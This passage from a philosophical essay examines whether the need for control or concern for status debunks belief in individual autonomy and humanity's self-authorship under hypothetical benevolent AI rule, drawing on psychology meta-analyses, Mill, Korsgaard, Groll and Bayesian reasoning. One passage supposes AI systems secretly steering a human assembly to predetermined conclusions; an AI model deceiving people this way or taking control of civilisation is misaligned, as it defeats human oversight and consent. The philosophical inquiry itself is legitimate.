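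Pride in the species should also produce a pattern of judgements that researchers could look for. Suppose a single human tyrant ruled the world as well and as permanently as AI systems would. Humans would still be on top, so someone moved only by pride in the species should feel no loss. Someone who dislikes having a superior should object to the tyrant about as much as to the AI systems, or more, because taking orders from a person is probably more galling.

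Other variations involve no superior. People would reject Lovett and Zuehl's lottery for partners, jobs and homes even though a lottery isn't anyone's superior, although whoever forced them to enter it might outrank them or look down on them. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, principals paid to avoid a random program, which wasn't their superior either. A concern with status can't explain much of either reaction, so some of people's attachment to individual autonomy must have another source, perhaps the need for control.

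The collective counterpart is Lovett and Zuehl's country with an algorithm in place of its legislature. If the algorithm is just a procedure, with no mind and no opinion of the citizens, it is hard to see how they rank below it. A reader who objects to the lottery and still thinks the citizens have lost something has grounds for both values that the status explanation doesn't undermine. But if a reader objects to the lottery and thinks the loss disappears once the superintelligence becomes a mindless procedure, the critic may be able to use the status explanation to undermine that reader's belief about humanity but not their belief about Marta.

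## Do control and status mislead us about what is valuable?

Thirst causes a hiker to believe that a drink of water would do her good. This doesn't count against her belief, because people usually get thirsty when they need water. So the critic of collective self-authorship must show more than that a need for control or a concern for status leads people to believe in it. The critic must also show that these motives are off-track, meaning that they produce the belief whether or not it is true, as a coin flip would. If these motives are more like thirst, the debunking argument fails against both humanity's self-authorship and individual autonomy, even if the motives fully explain why people believe in them.

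### What people gain from control

Perhaps people need control to live well. If so, that need is a reason to give them control, just as thirst is a reason to give someone water.

Most of the evidence comes from research on self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed. According to the theory, everyone needs autonomy, competence and close relationships, whatever their culture. Researchers typically ask people how free they feel to decide how to live, or whether their choices reflect their true interests, and compare the answers with ratings of happiness and life satisfaction. The result is a correlation between −1 and 1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other.

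*General Need for Autonomy and Subjective Well-Being* (Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda, 2017) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with 12,906 people, to test the objection that autonomy is a Western ideal that does little for people in collectivist societies. The correlation between autonomy and subjective well-being was 0.46, which means they shared about 21 per cent of their variation. *Relationships Between Experiences of Autonomy and Well(Ill)-Being for K-12 Youth* (Vite, Patall and Chen, 2024) made similar comparisons for schoolchildren, and *A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents’ Experiences* (Bradshaw, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) studied people in nursing homes.

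| Meta-analysis | People studied | Overall | United States | East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Mostly students and young adults | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Vite and colleagues | School pupils | 0.37 | 0.27 (with Canada) | 0.45 |
| Bradshaw and colleagues | Nursing-home residents | 0.33 | – | – |

The gap between 0.48 and 0.43 could easily be chance, although Yu and colleagues had only a 41 per cent chance of detecting a small real difference. Among school pupils the gap is larger and runs the other way. Vite and colleagues think that people who seldom feel autonomous may benefit more when they do. But when they looked at depression, anxiety and other kinds of ill-being, the link with autonomy was stronger in the United States and Canada (−0.40) than in East Asia (−0.26). No simple cultural explanation fits all these results, but none of them suggests that autonomy is good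 only for Westerners.

Slemp, Field and Ryan (2024) pooled 881 samples, with 443,556 people, and they too found a strong link between having others support one's basic needs and well-being. The link was broadly stable across cultures. Ryan, Duineveld and Di Domenico (2023) reviewed the theory's many meta-analyses and concluded that they support it. Ryan co-wrote both papers and the nursing-home analysis, so a sceptic might want more of this work from people with no stake in the theory. Vite and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, which would mean the true correlations are smaller than the published ones.

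A bigger problem is that nearly all these results are correlations between people's own reports, and these may arise because cheerful people feel freer. Bradshaw and colleagues found only two randomised trials in nursing homes, which provide encouraging but limited evidence. Giving residents more experience of autonomy reduced their anxiety in one trial and made them more physically active in the other.

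The best-known experiment on the subject is Langer and Rodin's *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). Langer and Rodin suspected that many nursing-home residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make. In a Connecticut home, the administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, and residents on another that the staff were responsible for them. According to The Skeptic's *Hotels and houseplants*, both groups received houseplants, but nurses looked after the second group's. Eighteen months later, the first group seemed to be healthier, and fewer of them had died.

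The study is worth knowing as history but is weak evidence. World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* records only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent. Each treatment also went to a single floor, so a better nurse or livelier neighbours could have produced the difference. McKnight's *Did a crackpot give a keynote speech at last month’s LeadingAge conference?* quotes a later correction in which the researchers conceded that the result on deaths was "only marginally significant". The psychologist James Coyne complained that scholars had cited the study 848 times and the correction six times.

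Larger studies have since followed people's sense of control over time. *Association between sense of control and all-cause mortality* reports that people with a greater sense of control were less likely to die over 12 years, after adjusting for age and other factors. But *Awareness of Age-Related Change as a Behavioral Determinant of Survival Time* found no such effect among the very old, and found some hints that a fatalistic attitude helped them. Perhaps control helps people less when they can no longer achieve much with it.

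### From a benefit to a final value

If the correlations do reflect a real benefit, people are usually right to want control over their lives. That is useful to know when considering guardians and nursing homes, but it would not show that running one's own life matters whatever its effects. Marta is healthier and happier under her guardian than she would have been without one, so anyone who thinks she is missing something must mean something other than health and happiness. A critic who thinks that only welfare has final value can accept every figure in the table and still recommend that most people run their own lives.

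A defender might reply that autonomy is *part* of well-being, so Marta is worse off in one respect, however cheerful she is. Some philosophers believe this, but a correlation between autonomy and well-being can't establish it, because researchers have to measure the two separately before correlating them. Yu and colleagues even left out measures that count meaning or personal growth as part of happiness, because people disagree about whether these make a life better.

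The researchers also measured autonomy in the sense used in self-determination theory, where it means endorsing what one does and does not require independence. Vite and colleagues excluded studies that only asked whether pupils had opportunities to choose. Bradshaw and colleagues describe "autonomous reliance", in which residents willingly accept help from their carers. So someone can have considerable autonomy in this sense while other people arrange much of their life. If Marta wholeheartedly goes along with her guardian's plans, she might score quite well, although she is hardly the author of her life.

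The evidence of benefit can also help the critic, because Wiegman's argument about punishment applies to authorship only if control has generally been good for people. Kumar and May describe a related argument by the philosopher Daniel Kelly about disgust, which evolved to protect people from germs. Missing a real infection does much more harm than skipping a safe meal, so disgust errs on the side of caution and often makes people recoil from harmless things.

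Dislike of being controlled may work the same way. Anyone who took over your ancestors' affairs probably meant to exploit them, and resenting the occasional kind helper would have done them little harm. A feeling that evolved under those conditions would be a fair guide to actual rulers but a poor guide to Marta's guardian or the imagined AI systems, because those examples stipulate good results. Readers may agree to set the danger aside and still feel alarmed. This evolutionary explanation is speculative and untested, but it is the best case for calling the need for control off-track. It counts equally against collective self-authorship and individual autonomy, since both examples ask readers to ignore the danger that the feeling exists to detect.

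### Who benefits from steering the far future

In the case of individual autonomy, the need for control is a good guide to what benefits people, even if it is doubtful as a guide to what is valuable for its own sake. It is harder to find anyone who benefits in the same way from humanity's control of the far future.

People alive today won't be there to enjoy it, and though people alive in 2700 might, the surveys ask about a person's own life. A woman living then who chooses her work and friends could give the most favourable answer to every question about autonomy, even while AI systems decide which technologies her great-grandchildren will have.

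According to group-based control theory, people can feel more capable when they belong to a group that gets things done, which is one possible benefit of collective control. Yu and colleagues also recommend more democracy for the sake of well-being, citing work by Downie and colleagues on political support for self-determination. But a national government affects how police, teachers and employers treat people every day, so the benefits of democracy may come from having more freedom in ordinary life. Nobody has shown that people benefit from humanity's control over events centuries away. If people benefit from the *feeling* that humanity is in charge, a convincing pretence would be enough. For example, AI systems could let a human assembly debate the future while secretly ensuring that it reached the right conclusions.

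A more promising suggestion is that some people see a point in their work only as part of a long human project. A medical researcher might lose heart on learning that machines would make every later discovery, and a good salary would not make up for that loss. But mainly people with such long-term projects would suffer this loss, and they might be just as happy contributing to a project that humans and machines shared.

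The appeal to well-being therefore supports individual autonomy more strongly than collective self-authorship. A critic could use this difference to defend letting people run their own lives while handing civilisation to AI systems. But the evidence about well-being does not support the belief that authorship has final value, either for individuals or for humanity, so the difference does not yet give the critic a way to debunk one belief without the other.

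### A sound complaint against being set below others

Concern for status has a more ambitious philosophical defence than the need for control, though it sounds less respectable. In *The Pecking Order*, Kolodny (2023) argues that people have claims against inferiority, meaning sound complaints against standing below anyone else. Philosophers usually explain what is wrong with paternalism or corruption, and what is right about democracy, by appealing to freedom or to the fair distribution of goods. Kolodny thinks neither is enough and that we have to appeal directly to the badness of being somebody's inferior. On the website Rorotoko, he calls this value "noninferiority" and says he came to it while teaching political philosophy, because the standard defences of democracy seemed to leave out the idea that it helps make citizens equals.

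If Kolodny is right, the status explanation can become a justification. The critic observes that people object to AI rule because they do not want to rank below anything, and Kolodny's view adds a reason to think that they should not have to. Their motive then resembles the anger of someone who has caught a business partner cheating. The anger may make the victim call the partner's conduct wrong, but it is a response to real cheating, and the victim would not have felt it if the partner had been honest.

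The critic can reply that anger may track whether somebody cheated, but it doesn't show that cheating is wrong. Dislike of inferiority likewise tracks rank without showing that rank is bad. Kolodny needs a further argument for that claim, and his main one is that claims against inferiority make the best sense of familiar convictions about politics. If dislike of inferiority also produced those convictions, they can't provide independent support. The defence is therefore weaker than it looks, although the critic would have to show that this dislike produced convictions as varied as the objection to bribery and the belief in the rule of law.

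Even if Kolodny's view survives this, it doesn't support the belief that the critic attacked. In *Rule Over None II*, Kolodny (2014) denies that democracy's value comes from realising a kind of autonomy or self-government. By the same reasoning, AI rule would be wrong because it places each person below something else, and it would not matter in itself that humanity had no part in shaping its history. Marta can likewise complain that her guardian has set himself above her, but she would have no complaint of this kind if luck had arranged her life instead. People who defend the two values by appeal to status can keep their objections to the guardian and the AI systems, but they need some other defence of authorship.

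### A ruler that claims no rank

In P. G. Wodehouse's stories, the valet Jeeves calls his employer "sir" but manages most of his life. An AI system could similarly call itself humanity's servant and ask for no honours, yet make every decision that shapes civilisation.

Whether people would be an AI ruler's inferiors depends partly on what makes a hierarchy. Valliere contrasts Kolodny with the philosopher Han van Wietmarschen, for whom a hierarchy consists in how people value one another. On that view, a ruler whom nobody regards as superior, and who regards nobody as inferior, might not be above anyone. Kolodny thinks unequal power or authority can be enough. He accepts that someone could then have power over another person without either knowing it, which he calls an "exotic possibility", and he doesn't think their ignorance would remove the inferiority. If he is right, an AI ruler that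 treated people politely would still be just as much their superior.

The harder question is whether people can be inferior to an AI system at all. A river that floods a town every spring has great power over the residents, but they don't rank below it. If AI systems are like the river in this respect, then nobody ranks above anybody else in the imagined future, at least in politics, since no human can overrule the AI systems. People might then be closer to equals than they have been under any democracy, and a concern for noninferiority could be a reason to welcome AI rule.

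If the AI systems are agents with purposes of their own, the complaint is much stronger, but it still requires extending Kolodny's theory, which is about relations among people. Kolodny also holds that claims belong to individuals and not to collectives, so humanity as a whole would have no complaint, but each person might object on their own behalf to living under a superior. Marta's objection doesn't require extending the theory, because her guardian is a person. So the defence of status, like the defence of control, is stronger in her case than in humanity's, and how much stronger depends on what sort of thing the AI systems are.

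### The charge of envy

A critic may suspect that claims against inferiority are only envy made to sound better. Egalitarians have long faced this charge, and Kumar and May list jealousy among the causes that typically make a moral belief unjustified. John Rawls answered the charge in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by distinguishing envy from resentment. Envious people are hostile to others' greater good fortune even when it takes nothing from their own, and would give up something themselves to see the others lose it. Resentful people think the others' advantage comes from injustice, so they owe an explanation of what is unjust about it. Rawls argued for his principles of justice by asking what people would agree to if, among other things, they were not envious. If the argument works, it doesn't matter that some egalitarians are envious, because someone without envy would have the same reason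 to accept the conclusion.

The distinction also suggests a way to tell which feeling someone has. Imagine an AI system that surpasses everyone at mathematics, music and medicine but governs nothing and leaves people alone. Someone who envies it would want it gone, even if that meant losing the medicine, whereas someone who objects only to inferiority in Kolodny's sense would have no complaint until it acquired power over people. If Marta wouldn't resent a more gifted sister who never interfered with her, envy is a poor explanation of her objection to the guardian.

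Some people would probably fail this test for humanity but pass it for Marta. A chess champion who hates losing to computers, for example, may not mind having gifted relatives. For such people, envy could debunk only the belief about humanity. But the critic would have to show this for each person, because the charge of envy is only a hypothesis until somebody checks it.

### Where the critic gets the word "irrelevant"

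Psychology can show that a motive influences a belief, but not that the motive is irrelevant to what is valuable. Calling the motive irrelevant is itself a judgement about value. Regina Rini argues that this is a problem for the debunker, because that judgement has psychological causes too.

Yeo, in *Defusing the Regress Challenge to Debunking Arguments*, explains Rini's argument using an experiment by Matthew Liao and colleagues. They asked people about a trolley case in which the side track loops back to the main one, and the answers depended on which other case people had read first. One could conclude that these answers don't track the moral truth, since the order of reading is irrelevant. Rini thinks that we infer this irrelevance from judgements about particular acts, which she calls the *basis set*. For example, we would not accept that an act is wrong for those who read about it first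 and fine for those who read about it second. Similarly, she says, you can't find out whether a cat is good at spotting spiders unless you can recognise spiders yourself.

The regress starts when the basis set resembles the beliefs being debunked. If some moral judgements are unreliable, similar ones may be too, so a responsible debunker has to check where the basis set came from. That check relies on further moral judgements, which need checking in turn. Rini concludes that the debunker never reaches judgements that can be trusted without further checking.

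Yeo answers that one can sometimes show that a process is unreliable without knowing the right answers. Suppose one box holds a spider and another a ball of dust, and only a cat can see which is which. If the cat pounces on each about half the time, you can tell it is bad at spotting spiders without seeing inside either box, as long as you know the contents stayed where they were. Similarly, in ethics you may only need to know that the truth about a case doesn't depend on the order in which cases are read, which seems obvious without surveying particular acts.

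He also thinks that Rini asks for too much checking. Finding a specific flaw in some judgements is a reason to look for that flaw in similar ones, and researchers can do so. For instance, researchers found that judgements about pushing someone off a footbridge did not vary with the order in which the cases were presented. A demand to rule out every possible flaw would be ordinary scepticism, and would prevent even opticians from testing people's eyes.

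Even where the doubt does spread back, it may weaken the argument without cancelling it. Yeo uses three numbers between 0 and 1. *D* is how strongly the argument undermines its target, *S* is how far doubt about the target spreads to the basis set, and *B* is how much the basis set supports the debunker's premise. If something raises the justification for the premise by 0.1, the gain that remains after the doubt has come back round is

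0.1 − (0.1 × *D* × *S* × *B*).

With *D* at 0.5, *S* at 0.7 and *B* at 1, that leaves 0.065, or about two-thirds of the gain. The gain disappears only if all three are 1. Yeo tentatively proposes that debunking works when our justification for trusting the basis set is stronger than our justification for trusting the target, and strong enough in absolute terms.

The critic of self-authorship does badly by this rule if the basis set is a conviction that it makes no difference who shapes a life or a future as long as the results are good. Few people find that conviction more credible than the belief that Marta is missing something. It may be closer in credibility to the belief about humanity, which people tend to hold less firmly. The same cause and premise could therefore debunk the collective belief and not the individual one, because the individual belief had more justification to begin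 with. But part of people's confidence about Marta may come from the need for control, and so not count as justification. The conviction that only results count is also a basic intuition about final value, much like the beliefs it is meant to undermine, so *S* may be high.

The critic could make a better argument by copying the two boxes. Suppose people judged human self-rule to be precious after an experimenter had made them feel powerless, and unimportant after a good day. The value of humanity's authorship can't depend on how the judge's day went, so at least some of these judgements would be wrong, and the critic could say so without deciding which. The same goes for judgements about Marta, whose situation doesn't change with the reader's mood. This argument would be fairer than the one critics usually make, because defenders of authorship could accept its premise. But the experiments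 on threatened control did not measure these judgements.

### Substantial or defective

Kumar and May describe a trade-off that May's *Defending Moral Judgment* sums up as "either substantial or defective, but not both". This trade-off protects individual autonomy from debunking much more than it protects collective self-authorship.

Belief in individual autonomy supports many other beliefs, for example that doctors need their patients' consent, that nobody should force a daughter into marriage, and that adults may take up dangerous sports. Only a very common motive could explain so many beliefs. The need for control is a plausible candidate, but it is hard to call that need plainly defective when satisfying it seems to do people good. A wish to dominate others is easier to condemn, but it explains almost none of these beliefs.

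The trade-off concerns broad classes of belief, and the belief that humanity should author its own future is much narrower. Kumar and May expect narrow debunking arguments, such as those against racially biased judgements, to succeed more often. Pride in the species could play a similar part here, since their list of defective causes includes favouritism, prejudice and jealousy. Such pride could be both the main basis of someone's belief that humans must stay in charge and a bad reason for it.

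Control and status may mislead us about what is valuable, but the studies of power gave this idea little support. Many people's belief that human self-rule is valuable probably has mixed causes. Someone who finds that their wish for it comes partly from pride has a reason to hold the belief less firmly, but not to drop it unless pride turns out to be its main basis.

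## Sparing individual autonomy by giving it independent support

Suppose the critic is right that people feel Marta is missing something, and that humanity under AI rule would be too, only because they need control or dislike ranking below others. Someone could still keep the belief about Marta if they had a reason for it that didn't depend on that feeling.

This other reason can spare individual autonomy alone only if it does not rest on the debunked feeling and does not support collective self-authorship equally well. Evidence that control makes people happier or healthier is not enough, because we should expect to find it whether or not authorship has value of its own. The best candidates are Mill's argument that choosing is part of a good life, Korsgaard's version of a Kantian argument about rational agency, and the argument that overriding a competent adult's choices wrongs her whatever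 the result.

### Mill on choosing one's own plan of life

Much of Mill's case for individuality in *On Liberty* is about its usefulness. People differ, so a life that someone else picks for them is likely to suit them badly. Society also needs people who try out new ways of living, since others can copy the ones that work. Gerald Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, collects similar claims from Mill, such as that each person knows their own circumstances best and that the public, when it interferes, probably does so wrongly. Dworkin points out that such claims can establish only a presumption against interference, because sometimes the outsider does know better. Marta's guardian knows better by stipulation, so none of these claims shows that Marta is missing anything.

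Mill has another argument that does apply to her. He grants that a man might follow a good path without ever using his own judgement, then asks, "what will be his comparative worth as a human being?" He says that people exercise their perception, judgement and even moral preferences only by making choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use.

This could support the claim that it is good to have well-developed faculties and use them, or the claim that it is good for a life to be one's own. A guardian could give Marta the first good without the second by training her to play chess brilliantly or settle other people's disputes while still choosing her career for her. Mill's best-known illustration supports only the first claim. He imagines machines in human form that build houses, try legal cases and say prayers, and he thinks it would be a great loss to replace the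 existing population with them. But that would be a loss of people, and a guardian who chooses Marta's career does not replace her.

Mill states the second claim most clearly when he says that a sensible person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode". Dworkin takes him to mean that being able to choose is good however unwise the choice. The sentence certainly reads that way, but Mill immediately goes on to discuss getting a coat or boots that fit, so he may have been thinking mainly about whether a way of life suits the person living it.

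In a charitable version of the argument, using one's judgement is part of living well, and deciding the main course of one's life is the most serious use of judgement most people get. The first claim has some support that a need for control doesn't explain. If a brain injury left a mathematician as cheerful as before but unable to follow a proof, most people would think she had lost something, even if she still made all her own decisions.

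A concern for status is harder to rule out. Mill compares people who don't choose for themselves to apes, cattle and sheep, and he asks about their *comparative* worth. Some readers may agree with him mostly because they don't want to be like sheep. Kahane mentions another possible off-track cause, Roger Crisp's suggestion that people may value accomplishment apart from pleasure only because early societies that valued it did better. A similar account could explain why people value developed faculties. It is speculative, but it would weaken Mill's argument even if concerns about control and status played no part.

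Mill also wrote a collective version in *Considerations on Representative Government*, where he supposes that a despot makes good laws, reforms bad ones and puts the best people in every post. He first objects that no human could know enough to do this, an objection that matters less if the despot is an AI system. He then sets the objection aside, which leaves a ruler of superhuman mental energy and a passive people who are "without any potential voice in their own destiny".

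He objects to what would become of these people. Few people think hard about questions when their thinking makes no difference, and people with nothing to do for their country stop caring about it. He even considers a good despot worse than a bad one in an advanced country, because mild rule weakens the spirit that people would need to resist a later tyrant. Most of this concerns the effects of despotism on character, and the assumption that the AI systems govern well excludes any harm that consists only in further bad results. The remaining harm is that each person loses one area in which to use their faculties.

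That is a real loss on Mill's view, but avoiding it doesn't require humanity to shape its own future. People could use the same faculties on a town council while AI systems decided the species' future. Mill considers a despot who allows councils and a free press, and predicts that public opinion would eventually force him to give way or fall. An AI system that nobody can overrule would face no such pressure. Mill adds that people under such a despot would know they held their liberties only by permission, but this objection concerns their standing, not their faculties.

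Mill seems to have valued collective self-rule largely for its effect on the people who take part. Chiu and Taylor explain in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* that he sometimes accepted an enlightened despot who would cultivate the virtues a people needs for democracy. He made a similar exception to individual autonomy for children, so this alone does not distinguish the two values. But Mill was also suspicious of collective authorship as such. He complained of "collective mediocrity" and thought that everything wise or noble starts with individuals, usually with one. The average person's honour, in his view, lies in being able to follow that lead with open eyes. By that standard, humanity could take nearly all its ideas from AI systems and lose little, provided that people understood the ideas and could refuse them.

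### Korsgaard on what anyone who acts must value

Mill needs readers who already admire strong characters. The Kantian argument is meant to persuade anyone who does anything at all, including people who feel no need for control. Korsgaard, in *The Sources of Normativity*, develops it roughly as follows:

1. Human beings can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, so they need reasons for what they do.
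2. They find reasons in the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as friend, parent or citizen. Korsgaard calls these *practical identities*. A psychiatrist, for instance, has reason to keep a patient's secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist.
3. A person could give up many of these identities, but nobody could give up all of them and still have reasons to act.
4. So anyone who treats some identity as a source of reasons must think it matters that a creature like them has reasons to live by.
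5. So anyone who acts must value their own humanity, meaning their nature as a being that acts on reasons.

*Valuing humanity* classifies this as a transcendental argument, one that turns a question back on the person who asks it. Anyone who asks for a reason to value rational agency is already relying on their own rational agency. If the argument succeeds, people can accept it without feeling anything about Marta, so debunking that feeling would not undermine it.

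The move from particular identities to humanity is open to doubt. *Valuing humanity* reconstructs the argument as claiming that people can see value in an identity only for what it contributes to having reasons and values to live by. But a father who gets up at night for a crying baby would probably say that his reason is the baby's distress. If the distress matters in itself, he need not trace its importance back to his own nature. Korsgaard follows Kant in holding that we wouldn't find things good if we didn't care about them. The argument most needs to persuade critics who believe that welfare is good whatever anyone thinks of it, and they will reject that premise.

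A defender who accepts Korsgaard's premise may not need independent support. As Kahane argued, debunking has force only if value is independent of people's attitudes. Korsgaard's view isn't clearly one on which value depends on attitudes or one on which it doesn't, since she also holds that a principle's structure determines whether it can serve as a law. But the more a defender treats human concern as the source of value, the less the critic's psychological claims threaten their position.

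The inference from "everyone must value their humanity" to "humanity is valuable" is also a large one. Korsgaard answers that the only alternative is to deny that anyone has reasons for anything, which is hard to accept. But if nobody can avoid a belief, people would hold it whether or not it was true, and the critic calls the cause of such a belief off-track.

Even if the conclusion is true, it may not help Marta. She acts on reasons every day, including when she decides to go along with her guardian. For Korsgaard, autonomy means being a law to oneself, and Marta has that as long as she acts. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* observes that, on Korsgaard's broader account, we universally value the identity of a potential citizen in a kingdom of ends rather than freedom in itself. The kingdom of ends is Kant's ideal community of people who make moral laws together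 and treat one another as ends. People can value Marta as such a citizen without thinking her life is worse because somebody else planned it.

Korsgaard must also get from valuing one's own humanity to valuing Marta's, and she concedes that consistency alone isn't enough. Consistency shows only that Marta's humanity is a source of reasons for Marta. Korsgaard therefore argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. If someone calls your name and you walk on, you are ignoring them, and you will probably feel that you owe them an excuse. If this is right, the guardian can't treat Marta's objections as mere noise, but Marta doesn't object.

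A collective version would require humanity to step back from its impulses and choose among them, and whether it can do so is a separate question. Korsgaard does allow that citizens, friends and spouses can unite their wills, and that the united will sometimes has authority over what each of them does. But the argument gets its force from the fact that nobody can act without relying on their own agency. People don't need to rely on humanity's agency in the same way, since nearly everyone who has ever lived has acted without supposing that the species was choosing its future.

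"Humanity" in this argument isn't limited to the human species. Korsgaard imagines alien scientists who face normative problems like ours. If AI systems also act on reasons, the argument gives people grounds to value that agency too, but no grounds to insist that *Homo sapiens* should decide what happens next.

### Wronging a person for her own good

On the remaining argument, Marta's situation is troubling because of what her guardian does to her. In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) describes two cases about Fatima, who loves loud concerts and will probably lose her hearing if she keeps going without earplugs. In the first, her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her at home. In the second, she would have to take Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob interferes with nothing that belongs to Fatima in the second case, but Groll thinks he wrongs her there too.

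Groll's explanation is that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for the sake of their own good. Other people may help, but they have to care whether their help is welcome. Gifts and surprise parties are usually fine because the giver can assume permission. Groll leaves open whether something more important could justify violating the right, but holds that a violation is always wrong in one respect, even if it saves Fatima's hearing.

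If Marta's guardian took over her life without asking, he violated this right, even if she was later content. If Marta, as a competent adult, had asked him to run her life, he would not have wronged her, but many people would still think she was missing something. So the missing value differs from the wrong. The argument gives a good reason not to treat Marta as the guardian did, which may be all some readers want from a defence of autonomy, but it supports the final value of authorship only indirectly.

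How much indirect support the right gives depends on where it comes from, and Groll leaves this open. If the right exists because people usually manage their own welfare best, it rests on another claim about usefulness. If it protects an interest in being the author of one's life, the explanation assumes that authorship is already valuable. If it comes from the standing of rational beings, it faces the same difficulties as the Kantian argument. Only in the second case does the right count as evidence that authorship has final value, and then only if we have reason to believe in the right before we believe in that value.

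Concern for status is an obvious rival explanation of why people think Rob does wrong. In *What's Special About the Insult of Paternalism?*, Fox (2019) says that paternalism is insulting because it treats someone as less than a full moral equal. He doesn't think this insult is special, since a burglar insults his victim in the same way, and he thinks genuine care for the person softens it. He thinks the most important objection is that paternalism intrudes on decisions that belong to someone else. That objection would remain even if the insult disappeared.

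Fox takes an argument from the philosopher David Enoch that helps separate injured pride from a sound complaint. Nobody has a moral claim to others' good opinion of their abilities. If the guardian privately believed that Marta was hopeless at choosing careers but left her alone, he might be mistaken without wronging her. If people objected to the guardian mainly out of injured pride, they should object to his opinion nearly as much as to his taking over. I suspect most would not, but researchers could easily test this.

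The argument also has a collective version. *Paternalistic Discrimination* (2024) argues that paternalistic policies aimed at particular social groups are disrespectful even when they benefit the people they interfere with, because they selectively deny some people's authority over their own good. Similarly, many people think that a kind colonial governor wrongs the people he governs. But the victims of the paternalistic policies are individuals, each with authority over their own good, and the wrong lies partly in singling them out, which AI systems that ruled everyone would not do.

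Authority over one's own good also doesn't cover most of what those systems would decide. No living person has a personal right to settle which institutions exist in the year 2700. The argument therefore needs a right that humanity holds jointly. Defenders might model it on peoples' right to govern themselves, but even that right would allow humanity to freely hand over control, as Marta could. After such a decision, the argument would give no reason to object to AI rule, at least on behalf of the people who had agreed to it.

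### A worked example with invented figures

All three arguments support individual autonomy more strongly than collective self-authorship, though none gives as much support as its proponents might hope. A small calculation shows why even a modest difference in support could matter.

In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo treats an intuition like a medical test result. An intuition is evidence for a claim to the extent that people are more likely to have it if the claim is true than if it is false. The figures below are illustrative.

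Suppose the starting odds that each value is final are 1:1, and that the probability of people having the intuition is 0.8 if the value is final and 0.2 if it isn't. Having the intuition then multiplies the odds by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. If independent arguments multiply the odds by a further 6 for individual autonomy and 1.5 for collective self-authorship, the odds become 4 × 6 = 24 to 1 for individual autonomy and 4 × 1.5 = 6 to 1 for collective self-authorship.

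Suppose the critic shows that the need for control would produce the intuition just as often if the claim were false. The probability of having the intuition if the claim is false then rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the same as if the claim is true, so the intuition no longer changes the claim's odds.

| What still counts as evidence | Individual autonomy | Collective self-authorship |
|---|---|---|
| The intuition and the arguments | 24/25 (96%) | 6/7 (86%) |
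| The arguments only | 6/7 (86%) | 3/5 (60%) |
| Neither | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) |

Debunking divides the odds by 4 in both cases, but it leaves someone 86 per cent confident that individual autonomy has final value, which is enough to reasonably go on believing it. Confidence in the belief about humanity falls to 60 per cent, little better than a guess. The critic can therefore agree with the defender that the same motives explain both intuitions equally well, and still debunk only the belief about humanity.

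A gap remains even if the debunking is only partial. If the probability of having the intuition when the claim is false rises from 0.2 to only 0.5, the intuition still multiplies the odds by 1.6, which leaves about 91 per cent for the individual value and 71 per cent for the collective one. Yeo also considers stories in which people might easily have lacked the intuition even though the claim was true. Lowering the probability of having it in that case from 0.8 to 0.5 leaves about 94 and 79 per cent, so this does less damage than the critic's charge that people would have the intuition anyway.

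Yeo adds that debunking lowers the confidence only of people who gave the intuition more weight than it deserved. Someone who believes in individual autonomy purely because of the arguments starts at 6/7 in this example and stays there.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the arguments multiply the odds by 6, which is probably too high. Mill's argument gives authorship some support, Korsgaard's mainly supports something else, and Groll's right may presuppose the value it is meant to support. If the arguments multiplied the odds by only 2, the individual belief would fall to 2/3 after debunking, close enough to 3/5 that it would be hard to justify treating the two values very differently.

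Multiplying the factors is also legitimate only if the arguments don't draw on the debunked intuition. Suppose someone accepts Groll's right because it feels wrong to hide Fatima's keys, and it feels wrong because they need control. Counting the intuition and the argument separately then counts the same evidence twice. In the worst case for the defender, both sets of arguments are products of the same need, so both factors fall to 1 and both beliefs end at 1/2, where they started.

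### Good reasons found late, and excuses

A defender of individual autonomy therefore has to show that the arguments for it are not just what Kahane calls rationalization, in which the motive behind a belief also makes the reasons for the belief look good.

Rationalizing can feel the same as finding good reasons, but the two should differ in how people respond when an argument fails. Suppose somebody shows a believer in autonomy that the Kantian argument is flawed. If the argument was sustaining the belief, the believer should become less confident. If the believer immediately finds another argument and is just as sure as before, and does the same when that one fails, the arguments probably weren't doing much to sustain the belief.

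The arguments for autonomy also have implications that don't serve a need for control. Korsgaard's argument gives people a reason to care about the agency of alien scientists, but a need for control gives them no obvious one. The right Groll defends would have forbidden Rob to hide even his own keys, however badly he wanted to manage the situation. Someone who accepts these implications is more likely to be following the arguments than someone who uses them only to protect their own choices.

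Researchers could go further by giving Mill's arguments to people with little need for control, such as the participants who would not pay anything to keep a decision. If Mill persuades them as often as he persuades everyone else, the need for control isn't what makes him persuasive. Researchers could also threaten some participants' sense of control and ask them to rate Mill's argument alongside an equally strong one about something unrelated. If the threat raised only the ratings of Mill's argument, that would be a sign of rationalization.

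An argument may look independent of the intuition but still depend on it because of how someone came to accept the argument's premises. Philosophers often adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. Kahane's example is Kant's Categorical Imperative, the principle that people should act only in ways they could will as a law for everyone. If philosophers accept this principle partly because it agrees with their intuitions, it can't support those intuitions once someone has debunked them. Kahane thinks the same would hold even if they claimed to derive the principle from pure reason, as long as their intuitions really drove their belief.

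This threatens Mill and Groll more than it threatens Korsgaard. Anyone who accepts that it is bad for the mathematician to lose her abilities, or wrong for Rob to hide his keys, relies on a judgement about a case. Korsgaard starts from a description of what it is like to deliberate, which people can check against their own experience. But her argument also does the least to show that Marta is missing anything.

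The difference between 6 and 1.5 may also reflect how much attention each value has received. Kahane remarks that people normally look for further justification of a view because they already have some reason to think it true. Philosophers have looked for justifications of individual liberty for centuries, but hardly anyone has spent long on whether humanity should author its own future. We should therefore expect more and better arguments for individual liberty even if the two values were equally well founded.

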